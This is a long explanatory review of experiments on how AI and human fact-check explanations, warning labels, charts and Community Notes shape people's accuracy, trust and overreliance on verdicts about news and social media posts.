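These ratings record people's impressions. For understanding, participants rated whether "the presented explanations are comprehensible" and helped them assess the articles. The verdict-only group also answered this, although it had seen no explanations, so its lower rating is hard to interpret. One of the two trust statements was "I understand what the AI-system does", so an explanation could raise the trust score just by making the system seem clear. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many people felt they understood an AI whose rule they could not name.

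Crowdworkers' trust after each article averaged 6.17 out of 7 across all versions, although a quarter of the AI's ratings were wrong.

### The two mislabelled articles

To measure how far people followed the AI, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to its rating they moved:

AI preference = (second rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

They set results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. If someone first rates an article 90% true, sees an AI rating of 10% and changes their answer to 70%, the score is (70 − 90) / (10 − 90) = 0.25. Anyone who agreed with the AI from the start and did not change their answer gets 1.

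Both groups followed the AI significantly less on the mislabelled articles than on the others, and the drop was larger for journalists. Compared with articles the AI correctly marked as clearly fake, the drop was 0.92 standard deviations for journalists and 0.66 for crowdworkers. Compared with partly misleading articles marked "rather fake", it was 1.22 for journalists and 0.65 for crowdworkers.

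However, both journalists and crowdworkers became less accurate on the mislabelled articles after they saw the AI's rating, and more accurate on every other type of article. Schmitt and colleagues show these changes in charts without giving percentages, so it is unclear how many people switched to a wrong answer.

They also conclude that written reasons led to overreliance, especially among crowdworkers. But their analysis of the mislabelled articles combines all three versions, so it cannot show whether people followed a wrong rating more often when it came with written reasons. They also don't describe the content of those reasons. Reasons supporting the wrong rating could have misled readers, while reasons based on the Snopes article would have contradicted the rating and helped readers reject it.

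Participants also rated their own media literacy, using statements such as "I can identify misinformation in news". Journalists who rated themselves highly did better on the mislabelled articles, but crowdworkers' accuracy on them fell regardless of self-rating. The two groups' average self-ratings were almost the same (5.73 for crowdworkers and 5.67 for journalists), although the paper's discussion describes the journalists' literacy as significantly higher. If the averages are correct, a questionnaire like this would not identify the people who most need protection from a wrong verdict.

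### A more cautious reading of the same data

A year later, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance" and can lead to overconfidence. This less favourable conclusion comes from the same experiment. Both papers describe 600 participants and 167 exclusions, and four of the test statistics for understanding and usefulness are identical. *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Schmitt works, also states that the later work incorporates the study of crowdworkers and journalists. A third paper, *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* by Schmitt, Csomor and colleagues, reports the same 433 participants, so the three papers count as one piece of evidence.

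The interpretations differ because the researchers focused on different features of the data. In 2024 they emphasised that crowdworkers improved after seeing the AI's rating and that the gap between them and the journalists narrowed. In 2025 they compared the spread of accuracy in each version. Median accuracy was highest with written reasons for both crowdworkers and journalists, but individual scores also varied more. For example, five people might get 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7 articles right without reasons, and 4, 6, 7, 8 and 8 with them. The median rises from 6 to 7, even though the lowest score falls from 6 to 4.

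Schmitt and colleagues suggest that written reasons left more room for individual interpretation, but they do not test this or report whether the differences in accuracy and spread were significant. The warning about overconfidence has less support because neither paper reports how confident participants were in their answers. The warning seems to refer to people's willingness to follow the AI when it was wrong.

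The later paper also analyzes what participants wrote. In the verdict-only group, 20.3% asked how the AI had reached its rating, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who saw written reasons. Both types of explanation therefore met some of the demand for this information. When participants described how they usually judge an article, about 69% of the answers mentioned the reputation of its source. Many participants, like the professional fact-checkers, wanted more information about sources and references.

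### When expertise helps

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research in which experts tended to reject even good AI recommendations, while novices tended to follow even bad ones. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The journalists had little reason to defer to an AI that was less accurate than they were, so their lack of improvement may not be another example of experts rejecting good advice.

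Journalists did improve in a user study for *MAD-Sherlock* (2024), a system in which several AI models debate whether a caption misrepresents a news photograph. Participants judged ten pairs of images and captions, read the system's explanations and then revised their answers. Journalists' accuracy rose from 70.0% to 82.2%, academics' from 60.7% to 79.3% and other people's from 56.7% to 71.7%. The system's own accuracy was 80%, higher than the journalists' initial accuracy, so it could help them. No group saw the verdicts without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

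Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, separated the explanation from the advice and included more experts. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied the answers, highlights and written reasons. In each condition, participants judged 20 responses, and the AI was right about 16 of them. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer:

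| Display | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: lay people | AI right: tutors | AI right: lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

(In the first row, "AI wrong" and "AI right" refer to the answers the AI would have given.)

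Lay people followed wrong advice more often than tutors did and rejected right advice less often. Across both groups, written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both made people take longer.

The written reasons seem to have made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. When tutors saw the reasons as well as the AI's answer, they made about 0.4 more errors on the four responses the AI got wrong (4 × 0.09) and 0.8 fewer on the 16 it got right (16 × 0.05). If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the reasons would have caused 0.9 extra errors and prevented 0.5. An explanation can therefore appear helpful in an experiment mainly because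 the AI is usually right.

The tutors were experts in a weaker sense than the journalists. They were 22 years old on average and, without AI, were no more accurate than the lay people (69.6% against 71.4%). They resisted wrong advice more than the lay people did but showed no sign of better judgement on the task itself, and their resistance also reduced how much they benefited from right advice.

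Familiarity with AI may matter separately from knowledge of the subject. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no AI experience were more likely than those with some to switch to the AI's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right, people without experience switched 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for people with experience. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, people without experience switched 76.7% of the time with written explanations and 72.6% with bar charts, compared with 51.1% and 53.0% for people with experience.

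## Trust in flags that cite wording and flags that cite evidence

The verdicts discussed so far all came from an AI, real or simulated. Human fact-checkers also flag posts, and readers may judge the same explanation differently depending on who they think did the checking. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied both the checker and the grounds for the flag.

They showed 291 US adults six headlines of varying credibility in simulated social media posts. The flags came from an AI system for some people and from human fact-checkers for others. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes three versions of the flag:

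- An evidence-based flag referred to information that contradicted the post.
- A wording-based flag pointed to suspicious or unusual phrasing.
- A "black box" flag gave no reason.

For the 5G claim, an evidence-based flag might cite the WHO's statement that viruses cannot travel on radio waves, while a wording-based flag might quote "what they won't tell you" from the post.

People trusted the AI about as much as they trusted the human fact-checkers. They understood the evidence-based approach better than the wording-based one, and they preferred some explanation to none. There could still be a modest difference in trust between the AI and the human fact-checkers, because with roughly 145 people per type of checker, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

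People found the wording-based flag harder to understand than the flag that cited evidence, even though it was much simpler than a row of SHAP bars. One likely reason is that it doesn't explain why the wording would make the claim false. A reader can see that "what they won't tell you" sounds dubious, but true posts use such phrases too.

### Two beliefs about machines

Liao and colleagues explain the equal trust with two mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to judge machines. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, define the positive machine heuristic as the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. The negative machine heuristic is the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. One person can hold both beliefs. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, both predicted how much people trusted the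 checker.

Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact‐Checking*, measured the two beliefs separately. They showed 506 people in Beijing an article promoting a conspiracy theory, with a label from an AI or a human fact-checker warning that it might contain unverified information. Participants then rated statements about the checker, such as that it "is error free" (the positive heuristic) or "lacks human intuition" (the negative heuristic). On a five-point scale, the AI checker scored higher than the human one on the positive heuristic (3.49 against 2.98) and the negative heuristic (3.30 against 2.30). The two groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the article.

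The same experiment also varied whether an AI or a human journalist had supposedly written the article, and those results show how two effects can cancel out. An AI author raised the positive heuristic by 0.54 points, and each extra point went with 0.33 points more credibility on a seven-point scale. It also raised the negative heuristic by 1.03 points, and each extra point went with 0.20 points less credibility:

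through the positive heuristic: 0.54 × 0.33 ≈ +0.18

through the negative heuristic: 1.03 × (−0.20) ≈ −0.21

The sum is −0.03, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that people did not care who wrote the article. Liao told Penn State that the team tested both beliefs because studies comparing only AI and human fact-checkers get many inconsistent results. Results could favour the AI if a study happens to remind people of machine accuracy, or humans if it reminds them of human judgement. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) had similarly found that people trusted AI as much as humans to moderate content, depending on which heuristic came to mind.

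The evidence for this account is partly correlational. Researchers can randomly assign people to an AI or a human checker, but they can only measure what people believe about the checker, and someone who already trusts a checker will probably also rate it as accurate. Agreeing that a checker "is error free" is so close to saying that one trusts it that the two would be correlated under almost any theory.

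Trust could also be equal because people notice whether a source is human or AI but do not consistently change their evaluations in response, as Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) report in *Normalizing AI*. This explanation is simpler because there may be no opposing effects to cancel out. Lan and colleagues' results for fact-checkers fit this explanation, because the AI label changed both beliefs about the checker but had no significant effect on the article's credibility, either directly or through those beliefs.

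In an experiment with 480 people, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that participants rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones and had more negative attitudes towards them. Fact-checks attributed to humans and AI working together got higher quality ratings.

### A clearer reason can raise new doubts

In Liao and colleagues' experiment, people understood evidence-based flags better, but these flags were also more likely to bring the negative heuristic to mind. These results are compatible because people can understand a reason without believing that the checker was competent to give it.

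When an AI flags the 5G claim and shows the WHO's statement below it, readers can easily follow the reason, but they can also see that the AI must have found the WHO page, decided that it was relevant and judged that it contradicted the post. Someone who believes that machines lack judgement has a reason to doubt each of these steps. A flag for suspicious phrasing suggests an easier job, scanning text for patterns, which the same reader may think machines do well. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told Penn State that people see AI as good at spotting telltale features of language and humans as better at "corroborating evidence from multiple sources".

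Sundar thinks people underestimate AI here, and that it can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently than humans can. But some doubt about its judgement is reasonable. For the claim about Jammu and Kashmir, the model had the right document but treated "never listed" as "removed".

Liao hopes explanations will help people calibrate their trust by letting them judge how the system reached its decision. Their trust is calibrated only if they trust wrong flags less than correct ones, and an average trust rating cannot show whether they do. A flag that cites evidence at least gives them a source to check, unlike one that cites wording.

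### Bar charts under a warning

Participants in Liao and colleagues' study preferred some explanation to none, and crowdworkers in Schmitt and colleagues' study trusted the AI more when it gave explanations. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite in three experiments with a total of 2,692 Mechanical Turk workers.

Participants rated the accuracy of 24 news items about COVID-19, half of them fake, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Every fake item carried a warning that an AI system had disputed it, and no real item did. Some people saw only the warning. Others also saw a chart with three bars, scored from 1 to 5, for the item's content, its source and the user comments below it. In one version, longer blue bars meant "more credible", and in the other, longer red bars meant "more false".

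The first experiment compared the blue chart with the warning alone. The chart was meant to reduce belief in fake news, but its only significant effect was to reduce belief in real news, which had neither a chart nor a warning. Seo and colleagues suspect that people learned from the charts to look at sources and comments, checked the unflagged items the same way, and decided that the AI had missed some fakes. Two of the real items came from CNN, which some Americans consider a source of fake news.

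The second experiment added the red chart. The table shows average ratings, with discernment calculated from them:

| Display | Fake items | Real items | Discernment | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 3.17 | 5.48 | 2.31 | 5.49 |
| Blue credibility chart | 3.22 | 5.41 | 2.19 | 4.98 |
| Red falsity chart | 2.89 | 5.33 | 2.44 | 5.18 |

People believed fake items least with the red chart. They also believed real items slightly less, though not significantly. Discernment was 0.13 higher than with the warning alone, but the effect of the display did not differ significantly between real and fake items (p = 0.32). The red chart may therefore have made people more sceptical in general.

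Seo and colleagues call this a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same information depending on how it is presented, but the two charts gave different information. If an item's scores were 1, 2 and 4, the blue chart showed them as credibility and the red chart showed them as falsity. Converted to falsity, the blue chart's scores become 5, 4 and 2, which average 3.7, compared with 2.3 on the red chart. The red chart therefore rated the item as less false, yet people believed the item less when they saw that chart. They seem to have responded more to the colour and the word "false" than to the length of the bars.

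In all three experiments, people trusted the AI most when it gave only the warning. In the first, trust was 5.51 out of 7 with the warning alone and 5.23 with the blue chart. In the third, it was 5.10 with the warning alone, 4.73 with the blue chart and 4.77 with the red one. Seo and colleagues suggest that people were used to warning labels from Facebook but not to the charts. They also cite an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which explaining how a label was made did not increase trust either.

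These charts also gave people reasons for distrust. The researchers assigned the scores arbitrarily, so Twitter could get a 1 as a source on one item and a 5 on another. Every blue chart also showed a high credibility score for a fake item in one respect, directly below a warning that the item was false. It is sensible to trust such a system less, but explanations that make sense may not lower trust in the same way.

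The groups may have differed in other ways too. People had to pass a comprehension test, which had three extra questions for those who would see a chart. In the first experiment, 413 people remained in the warning-only group and 297 in the chart group. If the longer test removed more careless participants, that could explain some of the differences in ratings.

### Telling people how reliable the AI is

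In the third experiment, Seo and colleagues told 968 people that the AI was "pretty unreliable" during one half of the task and "pretty reliable" during the other. But the warnings were accurate throughout, appearing on every fake item and no real one.

The description changed trust more than any chart did. Trust averaged 4.52 when people believed the AI was unreliable and 5.21 when they believed it was reliable. Ratings of real news rose from 5.35 to 5.68, while ratings of fake news hardly changed (2.16 and 2.14).

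The description of the AI affected belief even in the items it had *not* flagged, which makes sense because a missing warning is reassuring only if the AI catches most fakes. Suppose that 50 of 100 items are fake and that the AI never flags a true one. If it catches 45 of the fakes, 50 of the 55 unflagged items are true, or 91%. If it catches only 25, 50 of the 75 unflagged items are true, or 67%. Readers can't learn how many fakes the AI misses from explanations of its flags, because those explanations cover only the items it caught.

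The red chart's advantage from the second experiment did not reappear. People in all groups rated fake items so low that a chart had little room to lower the ratings further. People who saw only the warning also believed fake items less when told that the AI was reliable, but people who saw charts did not.

Telling users how often a system errs could help them more than a chart if the figure is true, but the participants had no way to check it. One sentence made them trust the AI more even though the AI performed no better, so a company could presumably gain as much trust by exaggerating its system's accuracy. Because every warning was correct, none of the three experiments could show whether charts or reliability statements help people reject a wrong warning.

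### AI and human fact-checks across political groups

Politics may also affect which checker people believe. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments that Jason Thatcher and colleagues ran with a total of 370 social media users in the US and the UK. Participants saw true and false posts on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post had an AI fact-check, a human one or none, and appeared to come from a source with a high or low reputation.

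AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news source. Thatcher suggests that conservatives find humans familiar and predictable, while progressives trust the technology. The sample is small for comparing political groups, and the news items date from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

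Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement…*, got a different result with a larger and more recent sample. She showed 1,450 Republicans fictional posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, which they could react to, repost or comment on. Participants engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled posts, and fact-checking labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels reduced it the most, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. An earlier Penn State study of content moderation also found that conservatives were more likely to trust AI.

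The two fact-checking studies measured different things, since people can stop sharing a post without believing it any less. Hegemann's study had no Democrats for comparison, so its results do not show that AI labels work better on Republicans than on others. The two studies do not support a general rule about which party trusts AI.

Trust may depend more on which AI is used. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

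A model's country of origin can have a similar effect. In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) showed 139 people in Singapore a fake health story, then showed it again with a label saying a "U.S.-based" or "China-based" AI had marked it as fake. The story's credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54 out of 5, but no group rated it twice without a label, so the label may not account for the whole drop. The two labels differed in effect by 0.32 points. About half of this gap (0.16) was linked to how credible people found the AI. Chua and Han conclude that the AI's credibility fully explains the gap, but the other half was almost as large, though not statistically significant.

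Political differences had much less influence when people could question the AI. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that searched left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and gave a verdict with reasons and sources. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5 before and after consulting a chatbot.

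In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points when the chatbot correctly called it true and fell by 0.78 when the chatbot correctly called it false. The chatbot's perceived politics made a difference only for true headlines that favoured the other side, where trust rose less if participants saw the chatbot as politically distant. In the second experiment, where people could choose their chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

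Wrong verdicts from both chatbots also swayed people. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false in the first experiment, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The experiments included no human fact-checkers and no chatbot that withheld its reasons, so they cannot show whether the reasons helped to bridge the political divide.

One experiment did vary how much people learned about the checking process. In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026), 526 people saw a political influencer's attack on a news outlet together with a fact-check. Attributing the fact-check to an AI made it no more effective, even among people who strongly believed in machine accuracy. But when the fact-check explained how the checking was done, people on opposite political sides differed less in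 how credible they found the checker.

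## Warning labels with and without an explanation

Facebook, X and TikTok have all put short warnings on posts that fact-checkers consider false. A warning takes a second to read, and a platform can use the same wording on every post. An explanation takes longer to read, and if it is about the claim, a person or a language model has to write a new one each time. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers compare a group that sees only the warning with a group that sees an explanation. Seo and colleagues used bar charts as the explanation. Two other experiments used sentences, in one case about why the claim was false and in the other about how the labelling system worked.

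### A GPT-4 sentence under a stop sign

In *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), Hsu, Dai and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations. In machine learning, these describe a small change to the input that would lead to a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if their income were slightly higher. For a false claim, the explanation describes how the claim would have to change to be true.

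The 24 claims, half of them false, came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers gave GPT-4 each false claim with PolitiFact's evidence, told it the claim was false, and asked for a short sentence of the form "If we were to say … instead of … the claim would be correct". One false claim was that only about 20% of asylum applicants qualify. GPT-4's sentence gave the correct figure as about 30%, based on approval rates since 2000.

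This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, because it compares the false claim with a true alternative. It works well when a single number is wrong. But for the claim that Social Security is a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4 wrote that the program has a similar financial structure "but with key differences", which some readers might take as partial agreement. Six of the 12 sentences left out the "instead of" part, and some were longer than 50 words.

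The 215 participants, all in the United States, each rated the accuracy of four false and four true claims from −3 to 3. They then read the same claims again. The control group saw no warnings. The tag group saw a stop sign with a warning text on each false claim, and the explanation group saw a stop sign with GPT-4's sentence. Everyone rated the claims again soon afterwards, and once more at least 24 hours later. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

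| | Before | Soon after | A day or more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| False claims, tag | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| False claims, control | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| True claims, explanation | 35% | 44% | 40% |
| True claims, tag | 33% | 52% | 49% |
| True claims, control | 35% | 37% | 34% |

(Answers in the middle of the scale did not count as correct, which helps explain why accuracy started below 50%.)

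Both the tag and the explanation helped people recognise false claims, and the difference between them was not significant at either time (p = 0.65 and p = 0.99). Hsu and colleagues had expected the explanation's effect to last longer because it gave people a reason to remember, but accuracy fell by eight points in the explanation group and six in the tag group. The experiment was small, with about 70 people per group and four false claims each, so the margin of error on the initial five-point gap is at least seven points either way. The explanation could therefore have had a moderate advantage or none.

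Accuracy on true claims rose by 19 points in the tag group and 9 in the explanation group, even though true claims carried no mark in any group. Hsu and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference. People may have inferred that a claim without a stop sign was true, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Averaged over true and false claims, accuracy soon after the warnings was 62% with the tag and 60.5% with the explanation, so the explanation had no overall advantage.

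The stop sign may have hidden a real difference between the groups, because both saw it and anyone who reacted to it without reading the text below would have given the same answers in either group. The researchers raise this possibility and suggest that the explanations' length and font size may also have put people off. The experiment also cannot show how well the sentence works without the sign.

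Every warning was also correct, because the researchers checked GPT-4's sentences by hand and put no stop signs on true claims. People could do well by trusting every sign. The researchers also excluded people in the two warning groups who reported seeing no attempt to debunk fake news. The results therefore leave out people who overlooked the warnings, as many users of a real platform probably would.

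### Explaining the system instead of the claim

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Increase the Effectiveness of AI-Crowd Generated Fake News Warnings?*, used a hypothetical system that combined an AI with ratings from ordinary users. Their explanation described how the system produced its labels. It was the same for every headline, so a platform would only have to write it once, but it gave readers no facts for judging a particular headline.

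The researchers asked 1,473 Americans how likely they would be to share 20 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 6. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every false headline, and a third saw the label with the explanation. The table shows discernment in sharing:

| | Discernment | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.267 | |
| Label | 0.402 | 0.135 |
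| Label with explanation | 0.484 | 0.217 |

Both gains were significant. Epstein and colleagues write that the explanation roughly doubled the label's effect, although 0.217 is only 1.6 times 0.135. The two gains differ by 0.082 points on the six-point scale. In their Bayesian analysis, which produces a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate, 11% of the values for this difference were below zero. The explanation probably helped a little, but the researchers consider the evidence inconclusive and call for a larger study.

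The model's other estimates suggest that the extra gain came from true headlines, if the researchers coded false headlines as 0 and true ones as 1, as is usual. Under that coding, willingness to share false headlines fell by almost the same amount with the label (0.155) as with the explanation (0.161), so the explanation did not make people more wary of the headlines it appeared under. Willingness to share true headlines fell by 0.020 with the label but rose by 0.056 with the explanation. The explanation may have reassured people about the headlines it did not appear under, perhaps because they now knew that a system was checking everything.

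The experiment may also have underestimated the explanation's effect. Before rating any headlines, people in the label group read a statement about how the system worked, so they had also received some explanation. When Epstein and colleagues later asked what kind of warning people had seen, those in the label group more often reported one with an explanation than one without. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether repeating an explanation under each headline helps.

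The explanation did not increase self-reported trust. The researchers asked six questions about the system's ability, good intentions and integrity, and found no significant difference between the two label groups (p = 0.33). Among more attentive participants, trust was lower with the explanation, but not significantly (p = 0.09). Both groups found the label about equally helpful. If the explanation improved sharing decisions, it apparently did so without increasing trust in the labels.

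It seemed to help people more if they were older, more conservative or less educated, or if they scored lower on a test of analytic thinking. These comparisons were not corrected for multiple testing, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The hypothetical system also never made a mistake, so the experiment could not detect overreliance.

### Detailed and brief corrections written by people

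Psychologists have tested human-written corrections for much longer, and many recommend detail. In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) combined 52 samples totaling 6,878 people and found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger reductions in false beliefs. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers, told the Association for Psychological Science that merely calling something false, or explaining it briefly, is "largely ineffective".

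The same analysis found that misinformation also persisted more strongly when corrections were detailed. These results can both be true because they use different comparison groups. The debunking effect compares people who got a correction with people who saw only the misinformation, while the persistence effect compares them with people who never saw the misinformation. If a false story raises belief from 10 to 50 and a correction lowers it to 30, both effects are 20. If a more convincing story raises belief from 10 to 80 and a detailed correction lowers it to 40, the debunking effect is 40 and the persistence effect is 30. Studies with detailed corrections may therefore have used more convincing misinformation. The meta-analysis compares different studies, so it cannot separate the effect of detail from other differences between them.

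In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) showed 2,228 Americans a series of headlines until they said they would share a false one. The 1,589 who did so then saw a made-up public reply to their post. The reply was either blunt ("it's definitely not true") or hedged ("it might not be true"). It also cited Snopes for one of two randomly assigned explanations, either that the headline was false or that it came from a website that makes up stories on purpose.

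Neither the tone nor the detail of the corrections had a significant main effect on how many people would reply, how far their replies accepted the correction, or how much they said their belief had changed. But the "detailed" version added only one fact, which was about the website and not the claim, and participants did not rate it as more informative than the simple version. Martel and colleagues warn that many of their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of style. Their experiment is weak evidence against detailed corrections because even the "detailed" version contained little extra detail.

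In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) tested fuller corrections in four experiments on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Some people read the myth first, others read the fact first, and in three experiments another group read only the fact. The format made little difference overall, although in one experiment people estimated scientific agreement on climate change more accurately when they had not read the myth first. The researchers conclude that format has little effect as long as the correction contains the key ingredients. They also cite earlier studies in which corrections with facts worked better than just calling a claim false.

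The American Psychological Association takes a similar position in its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. It recommends that corrections explain in detail why the claim is wrong, and considers a correction's tone and apparent source much less important.

By this reasoning, GPT-4's sentences should have worked better than the stop sign with a warning text, since most of them supplied a fact to replace the false one. The difference may have been so small partly because Hsu and colleagues had people rate the same eight claims soon after reading them, so people could answer correctly just by remembering which ones had carried a stop sign. Psychologists often test instead whether people still use the false information when reasoning about something related. For example, someone who remembers only the stop sign knows that the 20% figure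 for asylum applicants is wrong, but not whether the real figure is higher or lower.

### Explanatory notes on X

Community Notes, a feature of X, adds written explanations to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and X shows a note only if other volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared such notes with bare flags. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, each misleading post carried nothing, a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining what was wrong. The table gives the results on a 100-point scale. The middle columns show how much more or less misleading a post seemed than it did to people who saw no fact-checks:

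| | Trust in the fact-check | Misleading posts | Unmarked accurate posts | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | +7.1 | −5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 57 | +6.0 | −5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 63 | +9.6 | −3.2 | 6.4 |

(The gain in discernment here is the average of the improvements on misleading and accurate posts.)

People trusted the notes more than either flag, and the notes did more to help them recognise misleading posts. But the flags did more to raise belief in the unmarked posts, all of which were accurate, so the notes' overall advantage over expert flags was only 0.3 points and not significant (p = 0.33). Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern. The explanation did slightly better on false claims, and the tag did better on true ones.

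An experiment that marks every false item makes bare flags look better than they would on a real platform, where many false posts are unmarked. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding by De and colleagues that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display a note. Suppose a platform marks only one in ten misleading posts, and the other nine gain as much credibility as the unmarked accurate posts did. With expert flags, the average misleading post would then seem 4.0 points *less* misleading than without any fact-checks (0.1 × 7.1 − 0.9 × 5.2). With notes, it would seem 1.9 points less misleading (0.1 × 9.6 − 0.9 × 3.2). These figures likely overstate the harm, because people who rarely see a flag would probably infer less from its absence. Still, an explanation specific to one post may be safer than a flag, because it gives readers less reason to think that someone has checked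 all the others.

The advantage of notes over expert flags on misleading posts depended on the post's politics. When a note replaced an expert flag on a politically neutral post, both Trump and Biden supporters rated the post about 4.5 points more misleading. On posts that favoured the reader's own side, the increase was 4.5 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Biden supporters. On posts that favoured the other side, replacing the flag with a note made no significant difference, perhaps because people need little persuasion to doubt a claim they dislike.

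The notes in the main experiment carried no explicit warning, so the notes and flags differed in more than whether they gave an explanation. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 675 people, in which some saw a note alone and others saw a note with a community flag. Combining the two experiments, they estimated that adding an explanation to a community flag raised trust by 5.4 points and discernment by 2.5. This is the most direct estimate of what an explanation adds to a warning, although it compares people from separate experiments. The researchers also used only notes that raters with different views had found helpful, so these notes were among the best available.

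Unlike Epstein and colleagues' explanation, the notes increased trust. This may be because a note gives reasons why a post is misleading, which people can check, while people given a description of the labelling system mostly have to trust the process. Liao and colleagues likewise found that people understood flags citing evidence better than flags citing wording.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a study of Twitter by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman in which warning labels had no overall effect on how much people interacted with posts, but well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. Twitter chose which posts to label and how, so the posts being compared may have differed in other ways. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, concludes that there is not yet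 enough evidence to tell whether notes work against misinformation. It also cites a finding that notes lead to more angry and disgusted replies.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes on X. Human volunteers still rate these notes, and see a label saying that AI wrote them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one AI writer, built by their team at X, produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Many people who see an explanation under a post on X are therefore reading one that an AI wrote.

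In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, and wrote one if it did. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from volunteers. With "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes among politically neutral raters.

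Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, but the advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters (0.012) than among neutral (0.098) or left-leaning ones (0.095). It was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

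Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. On posts with both AI and human notes, they credited the AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% vs. 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% vs. 22.3%). But among ratings that were at least partly negative, they marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% vs. 25.7%), often because the AI had corrected a joke, satire or a personal opinion. AI notes were also longer and harder to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with seventh-grade for human notes. Hsu and colleagues suspected that long texts discouraged people from reading explanations.

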